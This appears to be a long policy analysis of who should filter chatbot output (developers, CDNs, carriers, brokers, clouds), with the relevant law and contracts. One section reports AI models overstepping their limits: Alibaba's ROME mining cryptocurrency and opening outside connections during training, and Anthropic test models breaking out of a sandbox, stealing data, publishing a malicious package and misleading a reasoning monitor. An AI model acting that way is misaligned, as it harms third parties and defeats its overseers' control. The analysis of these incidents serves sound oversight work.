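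In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues studied how Chinese and foreign models handle sensitive topics, using more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, mostly from early 2025. They counted a reply as moderated if the model refused to answer ("hard" moderation) or if the reply was evasive, misleading or full of warnings ("soft" moderation). DeepSeek's online model moderated 47.2% of its replies to statements about China, compared with 20.35% for the other online models.

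The team also ran DeepSeek's model on its own computers, without any filter the company adds when it hosts the model. On religious statements about China, the online version moderated 41.4% of replies and the local copy about 24%. The study's abstract says the local copy was moderated more heavily overall, but its detailed results show the opposite, with soft moderation in 26.8% of online replies and 23.2% of local ones. DeepSeek may therefore be adding a filter or extra instructions to the online version.

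A Chinese model run at home keeps some of what its developer built into it. When the team asked a local copy of Alibaba's Qwen 3 about the persecution of Uyghurs, the answer was that China had always pursued religious freedom. That answer came from the model itself rather than a filter, so a German who downloads the model could get it too.

### What developers moderate

A person who can't open Grok knows that something has blocked it, but a developer's moderation can be much harder to notice because an evasive reply looks like any other reply.

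In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked whether chatbots reply more cautiously to people on their web pages than to programmers using the same developer's API. They sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT by both routes. The abstract reports that 18% of each chatbot's web replies were moderated, compared with 9% of Gemini's API replies and 13% of ChatGPT's.

Those percentages come from GPT-4o, which compared the two replies to each statement and judged which was more moderated, so they aren't moderation rates. For Gemini, it chose the web reply 18 times and the API reply 9 times. For ChatGPT, it chose the web reply 18 times and the API reply 13 times. The other pairs were ties. If neither route were stricter, gaps at least this large would appear by chance about 12% of the time for Gemini and 47% for ChatGPT.

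| Judge | Gemini: web reply more moderated | Gemini: API reply more moderated | ChatGPT: web reply more moderated | ChatGPT: API reply more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Claude's judgments showed a large difference, but on ChatGPT's replies they matched the human judges' only 14% of the time. A separate classifier, which scored each reply individually, rated Gemini's API replies as more moderated than its web replies (89% against 78%). The team also collected only one API reply and one web reply per statement, and a chatbot's answers vary between attempts. The results justify further study, but they don't establish that web users get a more restricted service.

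The larger study found clearer differences between languages. The models moderated 33.8% of replies to prompts in Zulu, 27.6% in German and 22.4% in Portuguese. Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that the Zulu rate is high because developers have little Zulu text to train on, which would make it more a mistake than a policy. The models refused German prompts outright most often, at 13.3%.

Moderation also seemed to depend on the user's location. Replies to users in Russia had a moderation rate of 33.0%, against an average of 29.8%, but the mix of models may explain the gap. Only DeepSeek's, Anthropic's and xAI's online models were available there, and Anthropic's had the highest overall moderation rate of any model tested. Comparing locations within one model gives stronger evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50% of its replies to statements about German politics when the requests came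 from India, about 35% when they came from Germany and about 29% from Brazil.

The study defines moderation so broadly that it counted a reply in which Gemini disagreed with the claim that gay people are a burden on society. Few people would call that censorship, so these percentages are more useful for comparing models than for measuring how much lawful speech developers suppress.

### Comparing the censorship risk

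The risk depends on how many people are affected, how easily they can switch, whether anyone tells them, and how easily a government can force the decision.

| Who filters | Whom one decision reaches | Can they switch? | Are they told? | Can a government compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | All its customers, or the whole country if every carrier must comply | Seldom, except by using a VPN | Sometimes, through a block notice | Easily, because carriers operate under its laws |
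| CDN | Visitors to every site that uses it | Only by finding a service behind another CDN | It varies | Easily at home, and sometimes abroad, as with Piracy Shield |
| Gateway or API broker | Users of the apps behind it | The business can, but its users can't | Only if the app passes on the error | Easily for known companies, with difficulty for anonymous resellers |
| Developer | Users of its models in every country | Yes, if another developer's model will answer | Usually for a refusal, seldom for an evasive reply | Easily at home, and abroad by threatening to block the service |

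People who worry about network chokepoints can point to how few companies run them. In 2022, more than 20% of the web used Cloudflare's security services. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned after the Daily Stormer's removal that security companies often have few competitors and that others would soon face the tactics used against neo-Nazis. The requests Cloudflare received from authoritarian governments partly support this warning. If CDNs filtered AI traffic, asking them to block one more category would be a much smaller request than asking them to take an entire website offline.

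CDNs can at least be open about what they block. Prince and Starzak say that when a court orders Cloudflare to restrict content in one country, the company tries to show visitors a link to the order. They criticise internet providers that block sites without explanation.

A few developers are also chokepoints. When a developer trains its model to avoid a subject, the change affects users in every country, including those who reach the model through a gateway or broker. Developers also decide which countries to serve. Of the eight online models that Lipphardt and colleagues tested, only DeepSeek's was available in Cuba and Iran, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all turned away users in China. American sanctions and security policy probably explain some of these refusals.

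The best protection against any one developer's power is that developers moderate differently. On statements about sexuality in Germany, Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54.4% of its replies and GPT-4.1 only 6.9%. Someone who finds one model too cautious can try the other, as long as both are available. That protection would disappear if a law imposed the same rules on all developers, or if a carrier or CDN applied one filter to all their traffic.

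Moving the filter to an intermediary wouldn't take this power away from developers. An intermediary can block a model's answer but can't supply one that the developer has trained the model to withhold, so users would have to satisfy both sets of rules.

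## Incidents and proposals that favour an outside checker

A developer that filters its own models also decides how closely to watch them, and outsiders may not know if it stops watching. In separate incidents, models at Alibaba and Anthropic made network connections that their developers had not intended. Alibaba's staff learned of the connections from a firewall, while Anthropic took months to discover its incident. Justin Philip Flores, who develops education technology, uses this contrast to argue that developers can't be trusted to check themselves in his CircleID article, *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing*.

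### A firewall at Alibaba

Alibaba was training a model called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever scores well. ROME could run code, but only inside a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The traffic included probes of Alibaba's internal network and what looked like cryptocurrency mining.

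The team first suspected a badly configured server or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept coming, they compared the firewall's timestamps with the model's logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code. Without being prompted to, ROME had used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside address. Connections of that kind can let someone get around a firewall's block on incoming traffic.

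The firewall detected this without reading anything the model wrote, because the connections were unusual. The team still needed the model's logs to identify the cause. The firewall belonged to Alibaba, so it was independent of the training team but not of the company. It monitored traffic leaving the training servers, not the path between a user and a model, where a CDN or broker sits.

A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent causes no such burst of traffic. Flores accepts this point and gives his own example of a chatbot that encourages a child to confide in it instead of in their parents, which a firewall would not detect.

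### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs, and within a day it found three break-ins, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing exercises that required them to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had noticed.

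One model took passwords and several hundred rows of data from a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

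Hugging Face did detect the intrusion into its systems, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack run from start to finish by AI agents. But it didn't know whose agents they were until OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. As at Alibaba, someone other than the model's developers raised the alarm, and the developer had the information needed to explain what had happened.

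In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which raises the longest known delay from about three months to about seven. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July, it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, but by September it considered them misalignment and regretted having relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

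This is good evidence for outside review, because METR's upcoming visit brought to light an incident that Anthropic had missed. But METR is an auditor that Anthropic invited, not a company that carries Anthropic's traffic.

Network monitoring would probably have caught the break-ins much sooner. Nothing in these tests was supposed to reach the internet, so an alarm for any outside connection would have been enough. Such an alarm would be useless for most AI agents, which need the internet to do their work.

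The incidents are also weak evidence of how well developers' safety filters work, because Anthropic had switched its filters off to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later found that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the three main break-ins.

One of Anthropic's later experiments supports the case for a checker that sees less. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 single results from the same run, without the preceding text, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Context usually helps a filter, but here it misled the monitor. A developer could apply this finding as easily as an intermediary could, by giving one of its own monitors only part of the record.

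### Whose incentives are better

Flores points out that Anthropic had the transcripts on its own servers for months with no plan to look at them. He blames the company's incentives, and thinks the same incentives make developers unfit to police harmful replies. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence and had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It now runs a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen.

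It is harder to establish whether incentives caused the lapse, because Anthropic may not have imagined that its tests could reach the internet. But it began looking only after a competitor was publicly embarrassed, which suggests that developers search harder when they expect others to find out.

An intermediary that is independent of the developer can still have commercial reasons to filter badly. A gateway's customers are businesses that lose users when a filter blocks harmless requests, and a broker earns money from each request it passes on. Some brokers appear to have sold one model under another's name.

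### A delivery protocol modelled on email

Flores proposes a protocol that would give AI replies the kind of shared methods email providers use to verify senders, track their reputations and decide what to deliver. The large mail companies spread their rules by refusing mail from anyone who ignored them. He suggests governments could spread the protocol by requiring it in the AI services they buy and in any service that children can use.

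He has submitted a specification to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the internet's technical standards. Its main device is a "seal", which works roughly as follows:

1. The user's software sends a random number along with the prompt.
2. The provider signs a statement containing its own name, the model's name, the time, the random number, a hash of the prompt it received and the exact content of the reply.
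3. The user's software finds the provider's public keys in a signed register and compares them with a fingerprint that the provider publishes under its own domain name.
4. If everything matches, the user knows that this provider vouches for this reply to this prompt.

A broker that sold a cheap model as GPT-5 couldn't produce a valid seal with GPT-5's name on it. If the broker changed the prompt, the hash would reveal the change. The user's software would report it but not reject the reply, because intermediaries often add instructions or safety text for legitimate reasons.

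The protection has gaps. For replies streamed as the model writes them, the draft's two sample formats cover only the prose, not the commands that a coding agent runs, so a broker could still swap in a malicious command unless the provider published a broader format. The provider could also lie about which model it used, although the false claim would carry its signature.

*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (2026) specifies only proof of the sender, the first of the three parts that Flores wants. It leaves reputation and delivery decisions to others, and warns against treating a valid seal as a statement about safety. Flores knows of no provider that signs its replies yet, and no public register is in operation.

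The draft is also far from being a standard. Flores posted the first version, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, on August 3, 2026, and replaced it four days later. The IETF lists that version as an individual submission outside any of its publication streams. The replacement expires on February 8, 2027.

Flores declares a direct interest in this kind of infrastructure. His *Statement about IPR related to draft-flores-aidp-provenance* (2026) discloses a provisional patent application for a system that holds back replies and judges a model's behaviour over time. He says nobody will need a licence for what the draft specifies. The patent application places the check on delivery in software on the user's side, not with the developer or a network intermediary. His proposal therefore gives less support to filtering by CDNs and carriers than his praise for firewalls suggests.

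### Why spam is easier

Spam filters work on behalf of people who want them. A message filtered by mistake usually lands in a junk folder, where the recipient can find it. Spammers also write to many people, whose complaints help mail companies recognise the next batch.

Someone who asks for a nerve agent recipe won't install software that withholds the reply or complain about the provider that sent it. Many complaints about AI providers might instead come from people whom careful developers had refused, which would give the most careful developers the worst reputations.

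Reputation is also too crude a basis for filtering a service that is mostly harmless. A mail company can reject everything from a server that sends mainly spam. But a developer whose models gave one dangerous reply in 100,000 would have a nearly perfect record, and blocking all its replies would stop 99,999 safe ones for every dangerous one.

The comparison works better when whoever chooses the filter wants protection, such as a parent, a school or an adult worried about being manipulated. They could accept a few mistakes, as they do with email, provided they could see what the filter had withheld. A school could run such a filter at its own gateway without waiting for a new protocol.

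### Compute providers as regulators' helpers

Companies that rent out computing power are another candidate for an outside checker. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls them "intermediaries" because they stand between governments and AI companies, in a role like that of banks that help governments detect money laundering. They don't stand between the user and the model, though, and they often host the model.

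Heim and colleagues propose four roles for these companies: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. The table separates the tasks that need access to a customer's code or data from those that don't.

| Role | Task | Needs the customer's code or data? | Feasible in 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft | No | Against ordinary attackers, but not expert, well-resourced ones |
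| Record keeper | Keep records of customers and their computing use | No | Yes |
| Verifier | Confirm who customers are, what type of work they run and how much computing it uses | No | Probably |
| Verifier | Check the particular model or training data | Yes | Not without seeing code or data |
| Enforcer | Cut off a customer | No | Yes |
| Enforcer | Cut off a particular model | Yes | Not without seeing code or data |

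Most of these tasks concern customers and computing use, not what anyone types. For example, a provider can often tell training from everyday use by the number of processors involved and how they communicate. Heim and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which classifiers told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, but they caution that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator.

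The proposal does not cover services that offer ready-made models, such as Amazon's Bedrock, though Heim and colleagues say the same roles could help if governments wanted to regulate those services. It therefore gives little direct support for having an outside checker read prompts. The closest precedent they mention is that some laws already require compute providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

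The four roles do suggest a way to deal with open-weight models. A company that rents thousands of processors to offer such a model to the public would probably be visible to its compute provider. Without reading any conversations, the provider could ask whether the company runs a safety filter and cut off the company if it does not. Someone who rented a single machine would escape notice, because the scheme deliberately ignores small customers.

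Compute providers are not fully independent of developers either. Heim and colleagues point to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, and to Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. A cloud company may hesitate to cut off a developer it has invested billions in.

### One filter for many models

Developers' safeguards vary widely, so a filter at a CDN that served several developers could set a minimum standard for all of them. It could also keep working if one developer weakened its own filter to win customers.

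But a shared system can also fail for everyone at once, as Cloudflare's did in November 2025, when an outage cut many people off from ChatGPT. A filter would add another component to the CDN that could break. If it did, the CDN would have to either block traffic or let it through unchecked, as a gateway would, but for every AI service behind it.

A jailbreak that got past the shared filter would get past it for every model. This would matter most if developers had dropped their own filters and relied on the CDN's.

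### Evidence and privacy

An outside checker could also keep a record that the developer doesn't control. Anthropic's changing account of its break-ins is a good argument for such a record, which Flores considers a natural by-product of checking replies at the point of delivery. But a full record would require another company to store people's conversations, which could then be stolen.

Flores's seals would avoid this, because users would keep the signed replies themselves. However, a provider could later declare its signing key stolen, which would invalidate every reply signed with that key, and an outsider could not tell whether the theft was real. Flores recommends that anyone who may need the evidence also save a copy of the register and the result of the original check.

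Auditors can examine a developer's records without a permanent copy of everyone's conversations. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks. It covers interviews with staff, who may share confidential information, and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Such an audit can correct a company's account of what happened, but it comes too late to stop a dangerous reply.

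## What laws and contracts require of each party

METR could examine Anthropic's records only because Anthropic agreed. Contracts also determine most of what the companies between a user and a model owe each other. Few laws in Europe or the United States require anyone to put a safety filter on a chatbot, and those that come closest apply to developers or to businesses that run apps. Carriers and CDNs have broad legal protection for the content they carry, but they may lose that protection if they interfere with the content.

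### Carriers, caches and hosts in the EU

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) protects three kinds of intermediary from liability for illegal content that other people provide.

A "mere conduit", such as a carrier, only transmits information. Article 4 protects it as long as it doesn't start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the information. A "caching" service, such as a CDN, also keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery. It must not modify the information, and it must delete its copy promptly once it learns that the original is gone. A "hosting" service stores information for a customer. It is protected if it doesn't know the material is illegal, or if it removes it promptly after finding out.

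Article 8, reproduced in Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring*, rules out any general duty on these companies to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look for signs of illegal activity. An EU country therefore probably couldn't order every CDN to read all chatbot traffic to catch requests for nerve agent recipes. Courts and regulators can still order a company to end or prevent a particular infringement.

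Under Article 7, a company doesn't lose its protection just because it looks for illegal content, in good faith and with care, and blocks it. This mostly removes the risk that a CDN would lose protection by choosing to run a filter, which selects what gets through. But Article 7 covers illegal content, and much of what an AI filter blocks is legal. It also doesn't mention rewriting, so a broker that swapped a dangerous paragraph for a safe one would have a weaker claim to protection than one that blocked the whole reply.

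A bigger doubt is who "provided" a chatbot's answer. The exemptions cover information from a user of the service, not from the intermediary itself. A carrier can easily show that a reply came from someone else, but the company whose computers generated it will find that much harder, since no customer uploaded the text. The EU adopted the Act six weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and its drafters were thinking of web pages and social media posts.

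The EU's 2015 net neutrality regulation also generally forbids internet access providers from blocking or altering particular content, except to obey a law, protect the network or manage congestion. So even if a European carrier gained the ability to decrypt chatbot traffic, it would still need a law requiring it to filter that traffic.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A provider puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses an AI system in the course of its work. The business behind the chemistry-tutoring app is probably a provider, even though another company trained the model. A school that gives the app to its pupils is a deployer.

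The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026, and the changes took effect on July 27, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The main dates are now these:

| Date | Rules that apply from then | Who must follow them |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on the most harmful practices | Providers and deployers |
| August 2, 2025 | Documentation, and risk duties for the largest models | Developers of general-purpose models |
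| August 2, 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI; labelling deepfakes | Providers; deployers |
| December 2, 2026 | Two new bans; machine-readable marks on the output of systems that were on the market before August 2026 | Mainly providers |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as some used in education and hiring | Mainly providers and deployers |
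| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | Mainly providers and deployers |

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the December 2026 changes. The National Law Review gives the later dates and reports that the duties on general-purpose models were not delayed.

The EU AI Act's duties on model developers matter most for filters. A developer must give businesses that build on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. If the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the developer must also test it with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties don't specifically require a filter, but without one, a developer whose model could help someone make a nerve agent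 would struggle to show that it had reduced the risk.

The Act has no category for clouds or brokers. A broker might count as a distributor, meaning a company in the supply chain that makes an AI system available. But that definition refers to complete systems, and a broker usually sells access to a model alone. Distributors' duties also mostly concern high-risk systems.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. But the directive doesn't count information as a product, so a court will have to decide whether a dangerous answer is a defect in the software or merely bad information, like a mistake in an e-book.

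### Section 230 and Cox v. Sony

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection doesn't extend to anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information.

It is uncertain how Section 230 applies to a model's replies. A developer trained the model that wrote the words, so it seems at least partly responsible for them, as Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. A developer could argue that the model only responds to the user's prompt, drawing on text that other people wrote, much as a search engine does when it shows an extract. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide proceed, but the company had not relied on Section 230 at that stage,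 and the parties later settled.

The uncertainty is greatest for developers. A carrier or CDN has a strong claim to protection because it had no part in writing the reply. A broker's claim is probably also good if it passes replies on unchanged, but weaker if it adds its own instructions to the prompt or edits the reply. A cloud company that runs someone else's model is harder to classify, since its processors generated the reply but its staff had no say in the model's training.

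Section 230 also protects companies that block material they consider objectionable, as long as they act in good faith. An American CDN could therefore run an inaccurate filter with little risk of being sued by the people it blocked, or run no filter at all. This makes voluntary filtering easy to start, but leaves someone like the student with little legal recourse if a filter wrongly blocks her question. Whether the CDN may read the traffic to filter it depends instead on wiretapping and privacy law and on what its customers have agreed to.

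On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court made it harder to hold internet providers liable for their customers' copyright infringement. Record companies had sued Cox, a provider, for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were sharing music illegally, and a jury had awarded the companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the court's holding that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". The copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* points out that knowing some customers break the law isn't enough.

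The justices agreed on the result but not all the reasoning. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued separately that the law should leave room for other kinds of indirect liability.

Cox v. Sony is a copyright case, so it doesn't decide who is liable when a chatbot's answer injures someone. If courts reasoned similarly about injuries, a carrier would not be liable, and neither would a broker that sells ordinary access to well-known models. A broker that advertised models with their safeguards removed might be, because that looks much more like a service tailored to misuse. Either way, the ruling removes one reason for carriers to police their customers.

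### State laws

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) discusses three state laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require developers to write and publish a plan for managing severe risks, an approach that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as an emerging consensus.

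California's SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, with the heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

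All three laws address catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. SB 53 can also make a voluntary filter binding, because a developer that promises in its framework to filter weapons questions has to do so. But one dangerous answer that injures one person wouldn't normally count as a critical incident. The three laws also impose no duties on a CDN or a broker that trains no models of its own.

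Another California law, SB 243, comes closer to requiring a filter. It covers "companion" chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. The operator, meaning whoever offers the chatbot to the public, must have a procedure to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue. The law probably doesn't cover the chemistry tutor, which isn't a companion. SB 243 shows that a legislature can make one company responsible without deciding where the filter runs, because the operator could build the filter itself or buy it from a gateway.

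### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act proposed national rules for frontier models. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) says the draft focuses on developers and leaves most deployers outside its direct scope. DLA Piper warned that it could override the state laws. In July, its main provisions on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the duties in that bill vary with the developer's size.

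*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by December. A revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

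Neither the comparison by Hashim and colleagues nor the sponsors' summary of the SAFE AI Act mentions any duty for clouds, brokers or carriers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes requirements for "frontier labs". The comparison and the summary are short and may have left out a minor provision, and the sponsors of SAFE AI were still asking for comments on its wording in November. The proposals would still affect clouds indirectly, since companies that host a model would presumably have to stop serving it if the Commerce Secretary blocked it.

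SAFE AI's liability rule may not cover a chatbot's answer. The rule seems to fit an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers. When a user asks a chatbot for a recipe and then poisons someone with it, the user takes the action and the model only supplies the text.

An American law requiring intermediaries to filter would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge, and Pennsylvania's web-blocking law did not survive one.

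### What the contracts add

Developers fill many of these gaps with usage policies. OpenAI's terms make a business responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what its users do. OpenAI also encourages businesses to send a scrambled identifier for each user along with the prompt. If one user keeps asking for malware, OpenAI can then act against that person instead of cutting off the whole app.

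Anthropic has extra rules for businesses whose products serve children. In guidance accompanying its 2025 usage policy, it said it expected these businesses to have safeguards such as age checks, content filtering, and ways to monitor and report problems. If the chemistry tutor ran on Claude, its owner would therefore have a contractual duty to protect the student. No American frontier law imposes that duty. Anthropic could enforce it by ending the owner's access, but the student couldn't because she wouldn't be a party to the contract.

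Cloud contracts deal mainly with privacy. AWS keeps Bedrock customers' prompts from model developers, but it checks automatically for abuse and may ask a customer for an explanation. Customers can keep a full log of prompts and replies in their own AWS account if they turn logging on. The main exception to these privacy terms is Anthropic's 30-day storage rule.

Brokers mostly pass the developer's rules on to their customers. OpenRouter's terms require customers to obey the terms of whichever model they use, so a customer that uses ten developers' models must follow ten sets of rules. By default, OpenRouter records details such as the model, the time and the number of tokens, but stores the text only for customers who opt in.

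These contracts also usually limit what each company can recover from the next. A common cap is the amount the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A small business that spent $3,000 on a model and lost a $500,000 lawsuit could have to pay nearly all of it itself.

### One harmful reply

Suppose a 15-year-old uses the tutoring app at home and asks how to make a demonstration of gas formation more impressive. The model tells him which household products to combine and how much of each to use, and the mixture gives off a toxic gas. He tries it and is hospitalized. The app's owner had bought access through a broker, which sent the request to a cloud company running another developer's model.

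The boy's parents want to know why nothing stopped the reply. The app's owner says it turned on the broker's filter. The broker says its filter checks only requests, as its documentation states, and the boy's request was harmless. The cloud company sells a filter that checks replies, but its customer, in this case the broker, has to attach it. The developer runs a classifier for chemical weapons, which wasn't built to catch household accidents, and its usage policy left the protection of children to the app.

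All four accounts could be true. Each company did roughly what it had promised the next company, but none of them had promised to check the reply.

| Company | Legal duty | Contractual duty | Records it probably holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| App's owner | Ordinary care towards its users; in the EU, telling them they are talking to an AI | To follow the developer's policy, which reaches it through the broker | The boy's account and the conversation |
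| Broker | No specific duty to filter | To run the filter it sold and pass on the developer's policy | Time, model and choice of cloud company; the text only if someone turned on logging |
| Cloud company | No specific duty to filter | To keep prompts private and enforce its own terms | The broker's account; the text only if the customer or developer required storage |
| Developer | In the EU, documentation and perhaps systemic-risk duties; in some US states, a published safety framework | Few duties to the app's owner and none to the boy | Test results and model versions, but seldom the conversation |

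The table omits the carrier and any CDN because they would bear the least responsibility. They transmitted a reply they didn't write, and the carrier couldn't read it.

In the United States, the parents would probably sue the app's owner and the developer for negligence and for selling a defective product. Section 230 might protect one, both or neither. In California, AB 316 would stop either company from arguing that the AI had acted on its own, but each could still argue that the other was more to blame. In the EU, the parents could use the new product liability rules if the app was recent enough and the court saw the answer as a defect and not as information. If several companies are liable for the same damage under those rules, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

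The evidence might be hard to obtain. The app's owner knows who the boy is but perhaps not which cloud company answered him. The cloud company knows that the broker sent a request at 7:42 p.m., along with thousands of others. Only the broker can link the boy to that request, and it has no specific duty to keep the record needed to do so.

EU product law lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence and requires them to presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. The order covers only evidence that the company has, which gives businesses an incentive not to keep logs. OpenRouter's and AWS's customers also have good privacy reasons not to store conversations, but without those records it is difficult to find out whose filter failed.

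### Naming who does what

The contract between the app's owner and the broker could settle much of this before anyone is hurt by stating who checks prompts, who checks replies, which kinds of harm each filter covers and whether it works on streamed text. In the boy's case, a line stating that nobody checked replies would have exposed the problem.

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers that sets out the information and technical help they must give. The EU could extend that requirement to chatbots for children without deciding whether the filter should run at the app, the gateway or the host.

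Records could be fairly small. Each request could carry one random identifier along the whole path, and every company that ran a filter could store the identifier with the time and the filter's version, settings and verdict. Cloudflare's gateway already links its own checks to a request this way. With these records, an investigator could follow the boy's request from the app to the cloud company without four companies each keeping a copy of what he wrote. One of them would still need to hold the text for a while, and the app's owner is the obvious choice because it already has the conversation. The identifier also creates a privacy risk, because the companies could connect a user to a prompt if they pooled their records, so ordinary staff shouldn't be able to look it up.

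The user also needs somewhere to complain. Under European privacy law, two companies that jointly decide how to use someone's data must agree who does what, but the person can exercise their rights against either one. A similar rule for filters would let the student complain to the app about a blocked question and leave the app's owner to find out which company had blocked it. A related provision in the new EU product liability rules can make a distributor liable if an injured person can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor doesn't name its supplier within a month. A broker that could become liable in this way would have good reason to record where it sent each request.

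Small businesses can't negotiate terms like these with a cloud company, so the terms would have to come from legislation or from developers, who have the leverage to impose them. Anthropic's storage rule applied to every platform that sells its most capable models, and developers could impose a rule requiring brokers and clouds to name the party that checks replies in the same way. Anonymous resellers wouldn't follow such a rule, but investigators might be able to trace some of them if compute providers kept the kind of customer records that Heim and colleagues recommend.
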